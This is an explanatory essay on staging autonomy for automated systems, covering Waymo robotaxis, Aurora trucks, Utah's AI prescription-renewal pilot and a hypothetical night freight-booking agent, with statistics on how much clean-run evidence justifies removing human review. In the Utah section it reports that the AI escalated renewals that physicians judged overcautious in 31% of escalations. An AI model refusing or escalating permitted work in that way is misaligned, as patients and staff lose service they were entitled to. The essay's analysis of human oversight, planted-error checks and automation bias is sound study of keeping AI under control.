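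Waymo also limits who can ride. In Dallas, it admitted people from an interest list from February 2026 and everyone from August, after nearly 150,000 riders. It planned driverless tests on the city's freeways as the final step before offering freeway rides to the public. In newer cities, employees ride first. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo announced that phase for Denver, San Diego and Tampa in July 2026 and began commercial service there on 1 September. Restricting riders exposes fewer outsiders to risk inside the car, but it doesn't change the risk to pedestrians and other drivers.

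The service has since grown quickly. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five cities in about a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Its fleet had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, according to regulator data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

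The American company Aurora started its driverless trucks on a single route in April 2025, with daytime runs between Dallas and Houston. Jacobs, in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*, explains that later software versions added night driving, then El Paso, and then a 1,000-mile route between Fort Worth and Phoenix. By early 2026, ten of Aurora's 30 trucks were fully driverless, and the company reported over 250,000 driverless miles and a perfect safety record. That distance is far too short to reveal much about the risk of fatal crashes. New customers also start with only a few routes. Aurora says the carrier Value Truck will begin with two.

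A delivered load is worth as much to the customer on the first route as on the hundredth, but revenue from a few routes can't cover the cost of developing the system. Aurora had revenue of $3 million in 2025 and lost $816 million.

The first cases have to be useful as well as fairly safe, and the easiest cases may not be useful. Robotaxis can cross a city without using a freeway, and they leave freeways until last. Self-driving trucks start on freeways because a long-distance truck that couldn't use them would be nearly useless.

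### The safety record

Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Its earlier figures, up to March, show 0.70 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, against 7.25 for human drivers, and 0.91 against 2.42 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rate varied only from 0.57 to 0.93 across five areas, so its performance on ordinary streets seems to have carried over fairly well from city to city.

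The human figures include an estimate of crashes that people never reported to the police, and they exclude freeways. Waymo adjusts the figures for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day.

Three other studies, all involving Waymo's researchers, had similar results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* summarises one by Kusano and colleagues that covered 7.1 million miles and found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes. A later study of 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* in eWeek. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. The first two studies are peer-reviewed, but Waymo describes the insurance study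 as still under peer review.

Outside sources partly confirm this. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven vehicles have. It can't estimate how often they crash, but its results agree with the finding that Waymo reduces intersection and single-vehicle crashes most. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) includes the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it added cars.

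Jang also examines how much a record from some cities should count in another. In its simplest form, an insurer's estimate for a city is

*Z* × (the city's own rate) + (1 − *Z*) × (the average rate across cities),

where *Z* lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the city gathers data. With 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, Jang obtained values of *Z* between 0.12 and 0.46. The estimate for each city therefore still depended more on the shared record than on its own. For a city with no driverless miles, *Z* is zero, and the insurer has to judge how closely its streets resemble those elsewhere.

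### What happened on the freeways

Waymo introduced freeway rides in 2025, after many millions of miles on surface streets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* recounts that Waymo paused them in four metropolitan areas in May 2026 to improve how its cars handled construction zones, and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. After the company made corrections and returned to the freeways, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

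Nobody was hurt in either incident. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, and the company stopped freeway service in other states too. By 20 November, Waymo had announced a further recall over closed freeway lanes but was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

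Staging by case made it easy to withdraw autonomy from only the part that had failed. The cars still drove on surface streets, so the DMV could ban them from freeways without stopping the whole service. The freight company can likewise return international loads to the morning staff and leave the rest with the agent. But returning the cars to freeways after May was a mistaken promotion, and their good record on surface streets did not prevent it.

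### Hard cases inside and outside the limits

Success on the first cases can mislead an organisation about the rest. Suppose the freight agent gets 99% of domestic loads right but only 70% of international ones. At the end of stage 3, it earns the company about $18,300 a month. At stage 4, it is right in 89% of all cases, above the 87% the company originally needed, but it loses about $20,400 a month because most of its mistakes are on the most expensive loads. An average success rate is useful only if mistakes cost about the same in every case.

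Even a narrow domain contains rare hard cases, because a street that is easy for most of the day can still flood or have a stopped school bus on it. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they could drive past stopped school buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry the following November because most of the recorded violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an unoccupied car that encountered a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in April 2026.

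Some failures appear only when a system handles many cases at once. Waymo's robotaxis shut down during a power cut in San Francisco, according to CBS News. A trial with ten cars would not reveal that hundreds of stalled cars can block a city's traffic. Similarly, testing a freight agent on one booking a night can't show what happens when it tries to book the same few trucks for ten customers.

### The rule that admits a case

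The rule that selects safe cases adds a step at the start of the chain, and an error there defeats the purpose of the limits. If the freight company's rule mistakenly admits one international load and the agent books it wrongly, the $12,000 loss is more than stage 1 can save in three months.

The rule should rely on facts recorded by someone other than the agent, such as the destination and the declared value. If the agent itself decides which cases are easy, the same misreading of the papers can both admit a load and ruin its booking. When a fact is missing, the safe default is to leave the load until morning, because turning away a suitable load gives up only $600.

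The company can test the rule before the agent books anything. It can apply the rule to last year's 480 missed connections and ask a clerk to check whether any of the admitted loads should have been excluded. It can also add invented orders with a missing destination or a value in the wrong currency. The clerk should check some of the refused loads as well, since a safe rule is still useless if it admits almost nothing.

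A case can also become unsafe after the rule has admitted it. A map shows which roads are freeways, but not that workers closed a lane an hour ago. The vehicle has to notice the change and stop somewhere safe, so this part of the rule depends on the same sensors and software as the driving. California also lets emergency officials shrink the domain by telling an operator to direct its cars out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. At the freight desk, a case changes in a similar way when a carrier accepts a booking and withdraws at 3 a.m. The company has to decide before the first night whether to let the agent start again or have it leave the shipment.

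### A random share of the work

In the simplest form of staging by case, software teams send a small share of users, perhaps 1%, to a new version of a program and compare its errors with the old version's. If the new version does well, they increase the share. Otherwise, they return everyone to the old version. Baqar and colleagues use trial releases of this kind, limited to 20% of traffic, in their pipeline.

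If the team picks those users at random, hard cases appear about as often as they do overall, which avoids the bias of starting with easy ones. But random selection limits only the number of cases, not how badly each can go. If the freight company gave the agent two random loads a month, at least one would be international in 58% of months. Software teams can usually accept this risk because they can undo a bad release within minutes, but a wrongly booked load may already be on the road.

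The company could combine the two methods by admitting all domestic loads, then giving the agent a random half of them and leaving the others until morning. The company would see the full range of domestic cases and could compare the two groups directly. It could introduce a new model in the same way, starting it on one in ten of the loads that the old one already handles. Jang points out that each software release abruptly changes the risk an insurer covers, and a new language model may similarly make mistakes that the old one didn't.

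### Work that has no small version

Staging by case suits the freight desk because each shipment has value on its own, known facts about a load show whether a mistake with it would be cheap or expensive, and the excluded loads can wait until morning, as they do today.

The second and third of these conditions don't help if the first fails. Another freight company might pay a night clerk $7,000 a month and want an agent only to close the night desk. If the agent handles 26 of 40 loads, the clerk still has to be there for the other 14, and the company saves nothing. This work is all-or-nothing across cases, even if single steps could also be automated. The company could give the clerk other work for part of the night, but that isn't the benefit it planned for.

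In other work, easy cases exist, but nobody needs help with them. Automatic landing, for example, is most valuable in fog, because pilots can land without it in clear weather. An airline can practise automatic landings on clear days, but it gains little from them except evidence of how well the system works.

The freight company has a milder version of this problem with its international loads, which account for 70% of the possible loss. Running more domestic bookings won't test whether the agent can read customs papers.

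## Can a person hold the last step until the rest is trusted?

To test the agent on international loads too, the freight company could let it find a carrier, check the papers and fill in the order for every load, and have a clerk decide whether to send each order. Unlike in a shadow run, the agent's approved orders go to real carriers, so the correct ones save money.

As the agent's record grows, the company can loosen the clerk's hold:

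| Arrangement | If the clerk does nothing | What the clerk can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The agent doesn't book | Prevent any mistake she notices |
| Objection period | The agent books when the period ends | Prevent a mistake she notices in time |
| Check of every booking afterwards | The booking stands | Reverse it, if the carrier allows |
| Check of a sample afterwards | The booking stands | Estimate how often the agent is wrong |

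If the agent must wait for a clerk's approval and she overlooks its message, the company loses a $900 saving. If the agent goes ahead unless she objects in time, the same lapse can let a $6,000 mistake through. Reading a sample of one booking in ten does very little to protect individual shipments, since nine mistakes in ten go unseen, but the clerk can still discover that the agent has become worse.

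### Acts that wait and acts that can be undone

Software can delay an action without requiring anyone to approve it. Gmail, for example, can hold an email for up to 30 seconds so that the sender can take it back. The delay is useful only if someone checks the action during that time. If the freight agent chooses a truck at 1 a.m. and waits until 4:55 to book, nobody is awake to object, and another customer may take the space. The software could make better use of the time by running an automatic check, such as looking up the carrier's licence again.

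For work at night, a chance to reverse the act is more useful. Some carriers allow free cancellation until 9 a.m., and a clerk who arrives at 8 has an hour to check the night's bookings. Assume that cancelling a wrong booking in time reduces its cost from $6,000 to nothing and that the clerk never cancels a right one. If she catches a share *c* of the wrong bookings, the company breaks even when

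900*p* = 6,000(1 − *c*)(1 − *p*),

where *p* is still the share of bookings that are right. Without a check, *p* has to be 87%. It falls to 77% if she catches half of the mistakes and to 40% if she catches nine in ten.

Undoing a whole chain is harder, because several steps may already have changed something. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method for databases in *Sagas* (1987). A long job can block other users if the database locks everything until the job ends. They split the job into smaller transactions, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each of which takes effect immediately, and paired them with compensating transactions, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. The database then guarantees one of two results. Either the whole series runs, or it stops after some step *j* and the compensations run in reverse order:

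*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

A compensation reverses the effect of one step but doesn't return the system to its earlier state. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example, cancelling a seat has to subtract one from the current number of reservations, because restoring the old number would erase bookings other people had made in the meantime.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the method to groups of AI agents. The system keeps a record of the plan outside the language models and validates the agents' outputs separately, so that it can identify which earlier steps to compensate when a later one fails. The freight company could do the same by pairing each order with a cancellation and each message to a customer with a correction. But a saga starts compensating only after something reports a failure. If the agent books a carrier that can't legally take the goods, and the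 carrier accepts, every step appears to have succeeded. The company still needs someone or something to detect the mistake, and the carrier may refuse the cancellation.

Some final acts can't be adequately undone by any later action. A patient can't undo taking a tablet, and a pilot can't reverse a landing after touching down. A customer who has read a confidential price will remember it. A payment may be legally recoverable but lost in practice if the recipient has spent it. Many other acts are reversible only for a while. A physician can cancel a prescription until the pharmacy hands over the drug, and after that can only ask the patient to stop taking it. Before an organisation replaces approval with a later check, it therefore has to know how long the act stays reversible. It should also put the steps it can't undo as late in the chain as possible.

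### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying the whole sequence, from approval to sampling, on prescription renewals. In January 2026 it announced that an AI system from Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the first state-approved program in the United States that lets an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive rules for a limited trial, including the rule that only licensed professionals may prescribe.

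The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how an AI system renews prescriptions. Patients prove their identity and photograph an old label or pill bottle. The system reads the drug and dose from the photo and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national database. It then asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, what else the patient takes, and about side effects, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system.

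The system may not start or change a treatment. According to a memorandum of 6 May by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), it may renew about 190 drugs, which do not include controlled substances, injectables or short courses of antibiotics. The memorandum also describes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring as excluded. This is hard to reconcile with its proposal to require current laboratory values before the system renews apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots.

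News reports disagree about how physicians check the system. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which follows a Politico report, has them reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases. The agreement supports neither version. Its heading still reads "Draft", but the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025, and it counts patients across the whole program:

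| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter of 21 April, is consistent with this. It adds that phase two can begin only after phase one has been consistently safe, and that the reviews in phase two must soon follow the prescription. The agreement lists the measures Doctronic must report, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for them.

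How reviews are counted matters most for rarely used drugs. The agreement sorts its list into at least nine classes, so a count of 250 per class would require at least 2,250 reviews. If the count is 250 patients across all classes, with about 190 drugs on the list, some drugs could easily leave phase one without being reviewed.

### What the first five months showed

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician reviewed the case. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI passed the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, and the physicians judged 31% of these escalations overcautious.

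Out of 100 requests, the AI recommended 72 renewals. The first physician accepted about 66 of them, the second accepted about 4 more, and neither accepted the remaining 2 or so. The AI escalated the other 28 requests, about 9 of them unnecessarily.

The 97% approval rate overstates the system's performance because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. If a second physician had also read the accepted cases and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only 83% of the recommendations.

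Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data, and the sample was small. The State of Utah has since started an independent evaluation. Its slides for the medical board report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* makes this comparison a standard part of company reports, and it is a fairer test than perfect agreement.

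According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state welcomed the overcaution and was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. If it does so just before phase two, the physicians will have reviewed a more cautious system than the one that then acts without them.

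None of these figures measures whether patients are better off. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because most outcome measures were scheduled for later phases. The office had received anecdotes about round-the-clock service, support in several languages and convenience for pharmacists. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated the risk in its disputed cases as moderate at most. An outside security test did find weaknesses that a user could exploit.

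Phase one is still useful to a patient who gets a renewal without an appointment. It is much less useful to Doctronic, which initially charged $4 per renewal. If a physician costs $150 an hour, $4 pays for about a minute and a half of review.

### The medical board's objection

In a letter of 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately, pending further discussion. They objected that nobody had consulted the board before the launch, and warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story, dates the letter to March, but the state's reply confirms the April date.

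The state refused the next day. It argued that the program already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal in phase one, and that the policy office could change or cancel the program at any time. This is a reasonable defence of phase one, but the board was worried about the AI authorising renewals independently. Phase two removes the prior physician review that the state's answer relied on.

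The objections still had some effect. The policy office set up a working group with the board. Its May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and screening for signs of bleeding before the system renews drugs that prevent clots. It also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service that denied liability for malpractice.

The program has moved more slowly than Doctronic hoped. In July, ABC News reported that the company expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, still described a physician approving every renewal. The agreement's 12 months ended on 24 October. It allowed one extension of up to a year, but it is unclear from public reports whether the state granted it. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions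 Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), from 4 November, says only that the state kept the program and dropped two drugs.

Utah has reused the design. Nolla Health's system began prescribing eight acne creams and gels in October. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after they are issued, and then checks at least 10% each month. A weekly review will often come after the patient has started the treatment, which is easier to accept for an acne cream than for a blood thinner. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two further pilots, one for refills and one for pelvic floor exercises. HealthDay reports that both companies need the regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight.

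### Is the person's check real?

Approval protects patients or shipments only if the reviewer would notice a mistake. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by having 27 radiologists rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 scans. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

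Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases with advice from a language model to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a course on AI. Those who received only correct advice averaged 84.9%, while those who received wrong advice in three cases averaged 73.3%.

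Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of each gap comes from right advice helping. They also contain far more mistakes than a system close to promotion would make, so they probably overestimate how attentive reviewers would be, because reviewers who often find errors have more reason to keep looking than those who rarely do.

Outside experiments, people review fewer actions individually as they gain experience. Claude Code users with around 750 sessions use full automatic approval in over 40% of them, roughly twice the share among new users, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to supervise the agent generally instead of approving each action, which is sensible for code that they can restore but would be risky for payments.

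The Utah physicians questioned 9% of the recommended renewals, so they were not approving everything. But in most of those cases, the second physician disagreed with the request for more information. A reviewer whose objections usually fail may eventually stop raising them.

The Utah physicians also judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If that information left out a patient's failing kidneys, even a careful physician would miss the problem. The May memorandum explains that Surescripts records which drugs a patient has received, while a full health record can also contain laboratory results and notes from recent visits. The policy office recommended encouraging access to the full record without requiring it. It pointed out that physicians who cover for a colleague often approve ordinary refills with little individual review. The system should therefore be compared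 with hurried approvals as well as careful examinations, and the 91% agreement rate doesn't show which of these the phase one reviews resembled.

A person's name on a decision is even weaker evidence that the person checked it. Utah's agreement protects a physician who relies on Doctronic's system and whose only role is to be the named prescriber. Nolla's prescriptions will also carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them.

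An organisation can measure how well the check works by planting mistakes. The freight company could add 20 wrong orders to the clerk's queue over a few months, and use software to stop them from reaching a carrier. If she rejects 14, her catch rate is roughly 70%. How often she agrees with the agent doesn't measure this, because a clerk who approves everything would agree 100% of the time. The company could also hide the agent's choice in some cases until the clerk has made her own, but this would take up time that the agent was meant to save.

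### A reviewer at the freight desk

To keep approval at night, the freight company would have to pay someone to be awake. Suppose a night clerk costs $7,000 a month and rejects wrong bookings but doesn't replace them:

| Arrangement | Monthly result if the agent is right 90% of the time | If it is right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | $8,400 | $30,500 |
| Agent, and a clerk who catches every mistake | $25,400 | $28,300 |
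| Agent, and a clerk who catches half | $13,400 | $25,900 |
| Clerk who books everything correctly, no agent | $29,000 | $29,000 |

Even an inattentive clerk is worth her wage at 90%, but at 98% she costs more than the mistakes she prevents. In both columns, the company would do better to have a reliable clerk make the bookings herself, because once it is paying someone to be awake, the agent saves only her search time. A reviewer therefore makes sense mainly as a temporary expense, for the evidence her reviews produce.

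An on-call clerk paid $60 a case would cost the company $2,400 a month for 40 cases, instead of $7,000. If the agent is right 90% of the time, the desk would earn $30,000 with a clerk who catches every mistake and $18,000 with one who catches half. The company should plant its test orders in the middle of the night, because a clerk just woken by the phone may catch fewer mistakes than she does at her desk.

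## How much evidence justifies removing a safeguard?

The freight company pays its on-call clerk for every case, so it would like to stop using her once the agent can work without her. Before it lets the agent book alone, it needs evidence that the agent rarely makes mistakes. Simple arithmetic gives the minimum number of cases needed for that evidence.

### Counting clean runs

Suppose the agent gets a share *f* of its cases wrong, and that cases are independent. The probability that it handles *n* cases in a row without a failure is

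(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If this probability is 5% or less, such a record would be surprising from an agent that fails as often as *f*, so the company can conclude that its agent probably fails less often. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*).

For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so *n* is about 3/*f*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also means that after *n* clean runs, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

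| What the company wants to show | Clean runs needed | Time at 40 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| Failure below 13% (break-even) | 22 | Just over half a month |
| Failure below 1% | 299 | 7.5 months |
| Failure below 0.1% | 2,995 | More than 6 years |

The 95% means that an agent exactly at the limit would pass the test only one time in twenty, not that the agent has a 95% chance of being good enough.

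The right limit on the failure rate depends on how much harm a mistake can do. Reducing the rate from 1% to 0.1% would be worth about $2,500 a month to the freight company, which doesn't justify waiting years for proof. If a mistake can kill someone, even 0.1% may be far too high.

If exactly one run fails, the company needs 473 runs instead of 299 to show a failure rate below 1%, which takes almost a year. It has to decide in advance how many failures it will accept. If it plans to stop at 299 runs but continues to 473 whenever one failure occurs, an agent with a 1% failure rate passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If it restarts the count after every failure without changing the agent, even a bad agent will eventually pass.

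Strict tests also reject good agents. An agent that fails in 0.5% of cases, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a failure.

While the clerk approves orders, the company should count errors in the agent's original orders, not in her corrected versions. It also has to allow for the errors she misses. If she catches 70% of deliberately planted errors, the company needs 427 orders with no detected errors, instead of 299, to show that the failure rate is below 1%.

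The test cases also have to resemble the cases the agent will handle afterwards. The 22 runs in the table could all be domestic loads. The company needs 67 clean runs in total to show that each of its four groups of loads is above its own break-even point, and this takes more than six months if it tests one group after another.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same formula to driverless cars. American traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. With 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, that would take about 12.5 years.

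Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take even more driving, about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so about 4 million miles without one would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, so developers also needed other methods.

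By June 2026, ten years later, Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, almost the 275 million required if there were no deaths. But a Tucson news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so this death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

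A stricter target requires even more miles. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates that showing that a system fails half as often as humans, with a safety factor of two, would take 844 million miles without a failure. Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

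For more common harms, the record is already convincing. Waymo had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected from its human benchmark, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million miles.

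The IIHS results also show how unreliable a small sample can be. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but 4% above it in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. Jacobs adds in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, against 8% of crashes involving human drivers. IIHS could calculate these rates only because Waymo publishes its mileage, which other companies don't have to do. Similarly, an office that records its agent's mistakes but not its total number of cases couldn't calculate the agent's error rate.

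Waymo collected these miles after it had removed the driver, so they can't have justified the decision to remove him. The thresholds that regulators and developers set in advance are necessarily much lower. The table shows what some of them would establish if no failure occurred:

| Threshold | Clean record | Failure rate it rules out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top trust tier for software agents | 100 deployments | 3% or more |
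| Utah prescriptions, phase one | 250 patients | 1.2% or more |
| Utah prescriptions, phases one and two | 1,250 patients | 0.24% or more |
| California driverless cars | 50,000 test miles | 60 or more failures per million miles |

In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. An average driver would therefore have an 83% chance of completing California's 50,000 miles without an injury crash. These thresholds can stop a plainly unfit system, but most of the evidence that a system rarely causes serious harm has to come from elsewhere.

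### Testing the steps or the chain

The freight company would need more test runs if it tested the five steps separately instead of testing the whole chain. If it wants the chain to fail in fewer than 1% of cases and divides that allowance equally among the steps, each step may fail at most 0.2% of the time. Showing that takes about 1,500 clean runs per step, five times as many as testing the chain directly. To be 95% confident about all five steps together, the company can test each at 99% confidence, which takes about 2,300 clean runs per step.

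Treating the records of the five steps as a single test reduces the number of runs needed. If the steps fail independently, 299 clean runs of every step are as good as 299 clean runs of the whole chain. This alone saves no runs compared with testing the whole chain, because each step still has to run 299 times.

Step tests therefore help only if the company can run the individual steps faster than the whole chain. It can check the agent's reading of 3,000 old documents in a day, but only 40 real bookings come in each month. Even if the company allowed the other four steps a failure rate of only 0.1% each, leaving 0.6% for booking, it would need about 500 bookings without a failure, which would take about a year. Testing on a copy of the booking system would be faster but would give weaker evidence.

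Testing each step separately can also miss failures that occur together. Suppose the agent chooses an unlicensed carrier in 2% of cases, and its check of the papers catches 95% of unlicensed carriers in a separate test. If the two steps fail independently, 0.1% of bookings go to an unlicensed carrier. But if the agent chose those carriers because it misread a licence code, it may misread the same code during the check. If it does so every time, 2% of bookings go to an unlicensed carrier, twenty times the rate calculated from the separate tests.

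Other failures happen at the handover between steps. The agent may correctly find that a carrier closes at 5 a.m. local time, then book as if that meant 5 a.m. in the company's time zone. Each step passes its own test, but the booking arrives too late. Sure gives the example of a purchasing agent that identifies the right supplier but acts under the wrong person's authority.

Testing the whole chain catches these failures if they occur during the test, but the cases may still not be independent. Seven months of freight might include only two bad storms. If the agent fails mainly on storm nights, 300 clean shipments provide little evidence about how it handles storms, so the company should count storm nights instead of shipments.

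### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the overall claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Waymo prepares one before it releases a configuration of its driving system. It breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and assesses its claims and evidence against those criteria. After the release, it uses crash records to check whether this process led to the right decision.

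Simulation can support claims about events that are too rare to wait for. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in their place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a company's own simulation of selected crashes, but it provided evidence about fatal situations without putting anyone at risk.

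The freight company could combine its sources in a similar way:

| Source | Good evidence for | Weak evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow runs | Reading documents and choosing carriers in real cases | Anything that depends on a carrier's reply |
| Simulation | What the agent does after a rare fault | How often the fault occurs |
| Orders that a clerk reviews | How often the agent's orders are wrong, after allowing for mistakes she misses | Mistakes she can't see in the order |
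| Live bookings of selected loads | The failure rate for those loads | Other loads |

In real use, 0.5% of booking confirmations get lost. If the company simulates 100 such losses and the agent never books a second truck, the company can be 95% confident that the agent double-books after fewer than 3% of lost confirmations. Double-bookings from this cause would then affect fewer than 0.015% of all bookings (3% of 0.5%). Showing the same thing with live bookings alone would take about 20,000 bookings without a double-booking, or 42 years.

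The argument works only if the simulated fault resembles the real one and the 0.5% figure is accurate. The company also can't count 100 simulated bookings and 200 live ones as 300 clean runs, because the simulated bookings test only one kind of fault, not the agent's average performance.

A safety case can also rest on controls that don't depend on the agent's judgement. Sure argues that logs can prove what happened but not that a control would have stopped a forbidden action. In one of his examples, an agent may prepare a $75,000 payment, but other software must hold the payment until it has the required approval. If separate software limits the freight agent to two bookings a night, an engineer can test the limit directly by trying to make a third booking. That takes far fewer runs than showing that the agent would never try.

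Any safety case covers only the hazards somebody thought of. A period of live bookings partly compensates for this. If 300 real bookings all go well, the company can be fairly confident that all hazards together, including those nobody listed, cause fewer than 1% of similar bookings to fail.

### When the model changes

A new version of the language model weakens the evidence that the company gathered with the old one. If the company starts counting from zero with each version, the supplier's release schedule limits how low a failure rate the company can demonstrate. With a new version every three months, each version handles only 120 cases, and even if none of them fail, the company can't show that the failure rate is below about 2.5%.

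Waymo combines miles from all its software releases in its crash statistics, because dividing them by release would leave too little data for each. This is a sensible way to establish whether its cars have been safer than human drivers, but it doesn't show that the next release will be. Waymo therefore evaluates every new release separately before it goes on the road.

The freight company could keep using the old version for as long as the supplier allows while testing the new one on stored cases. If both versions make the same choice in 490 of 500 cases, a clerk has to examine only the other 10. If the new version did no worse in any of those, the company can be 95% confident that it does worse in fewer than 0.6% of similar cases. This comparison covers only what the agent does before it books, so the company should still introduce the new version on a small share of live loads.

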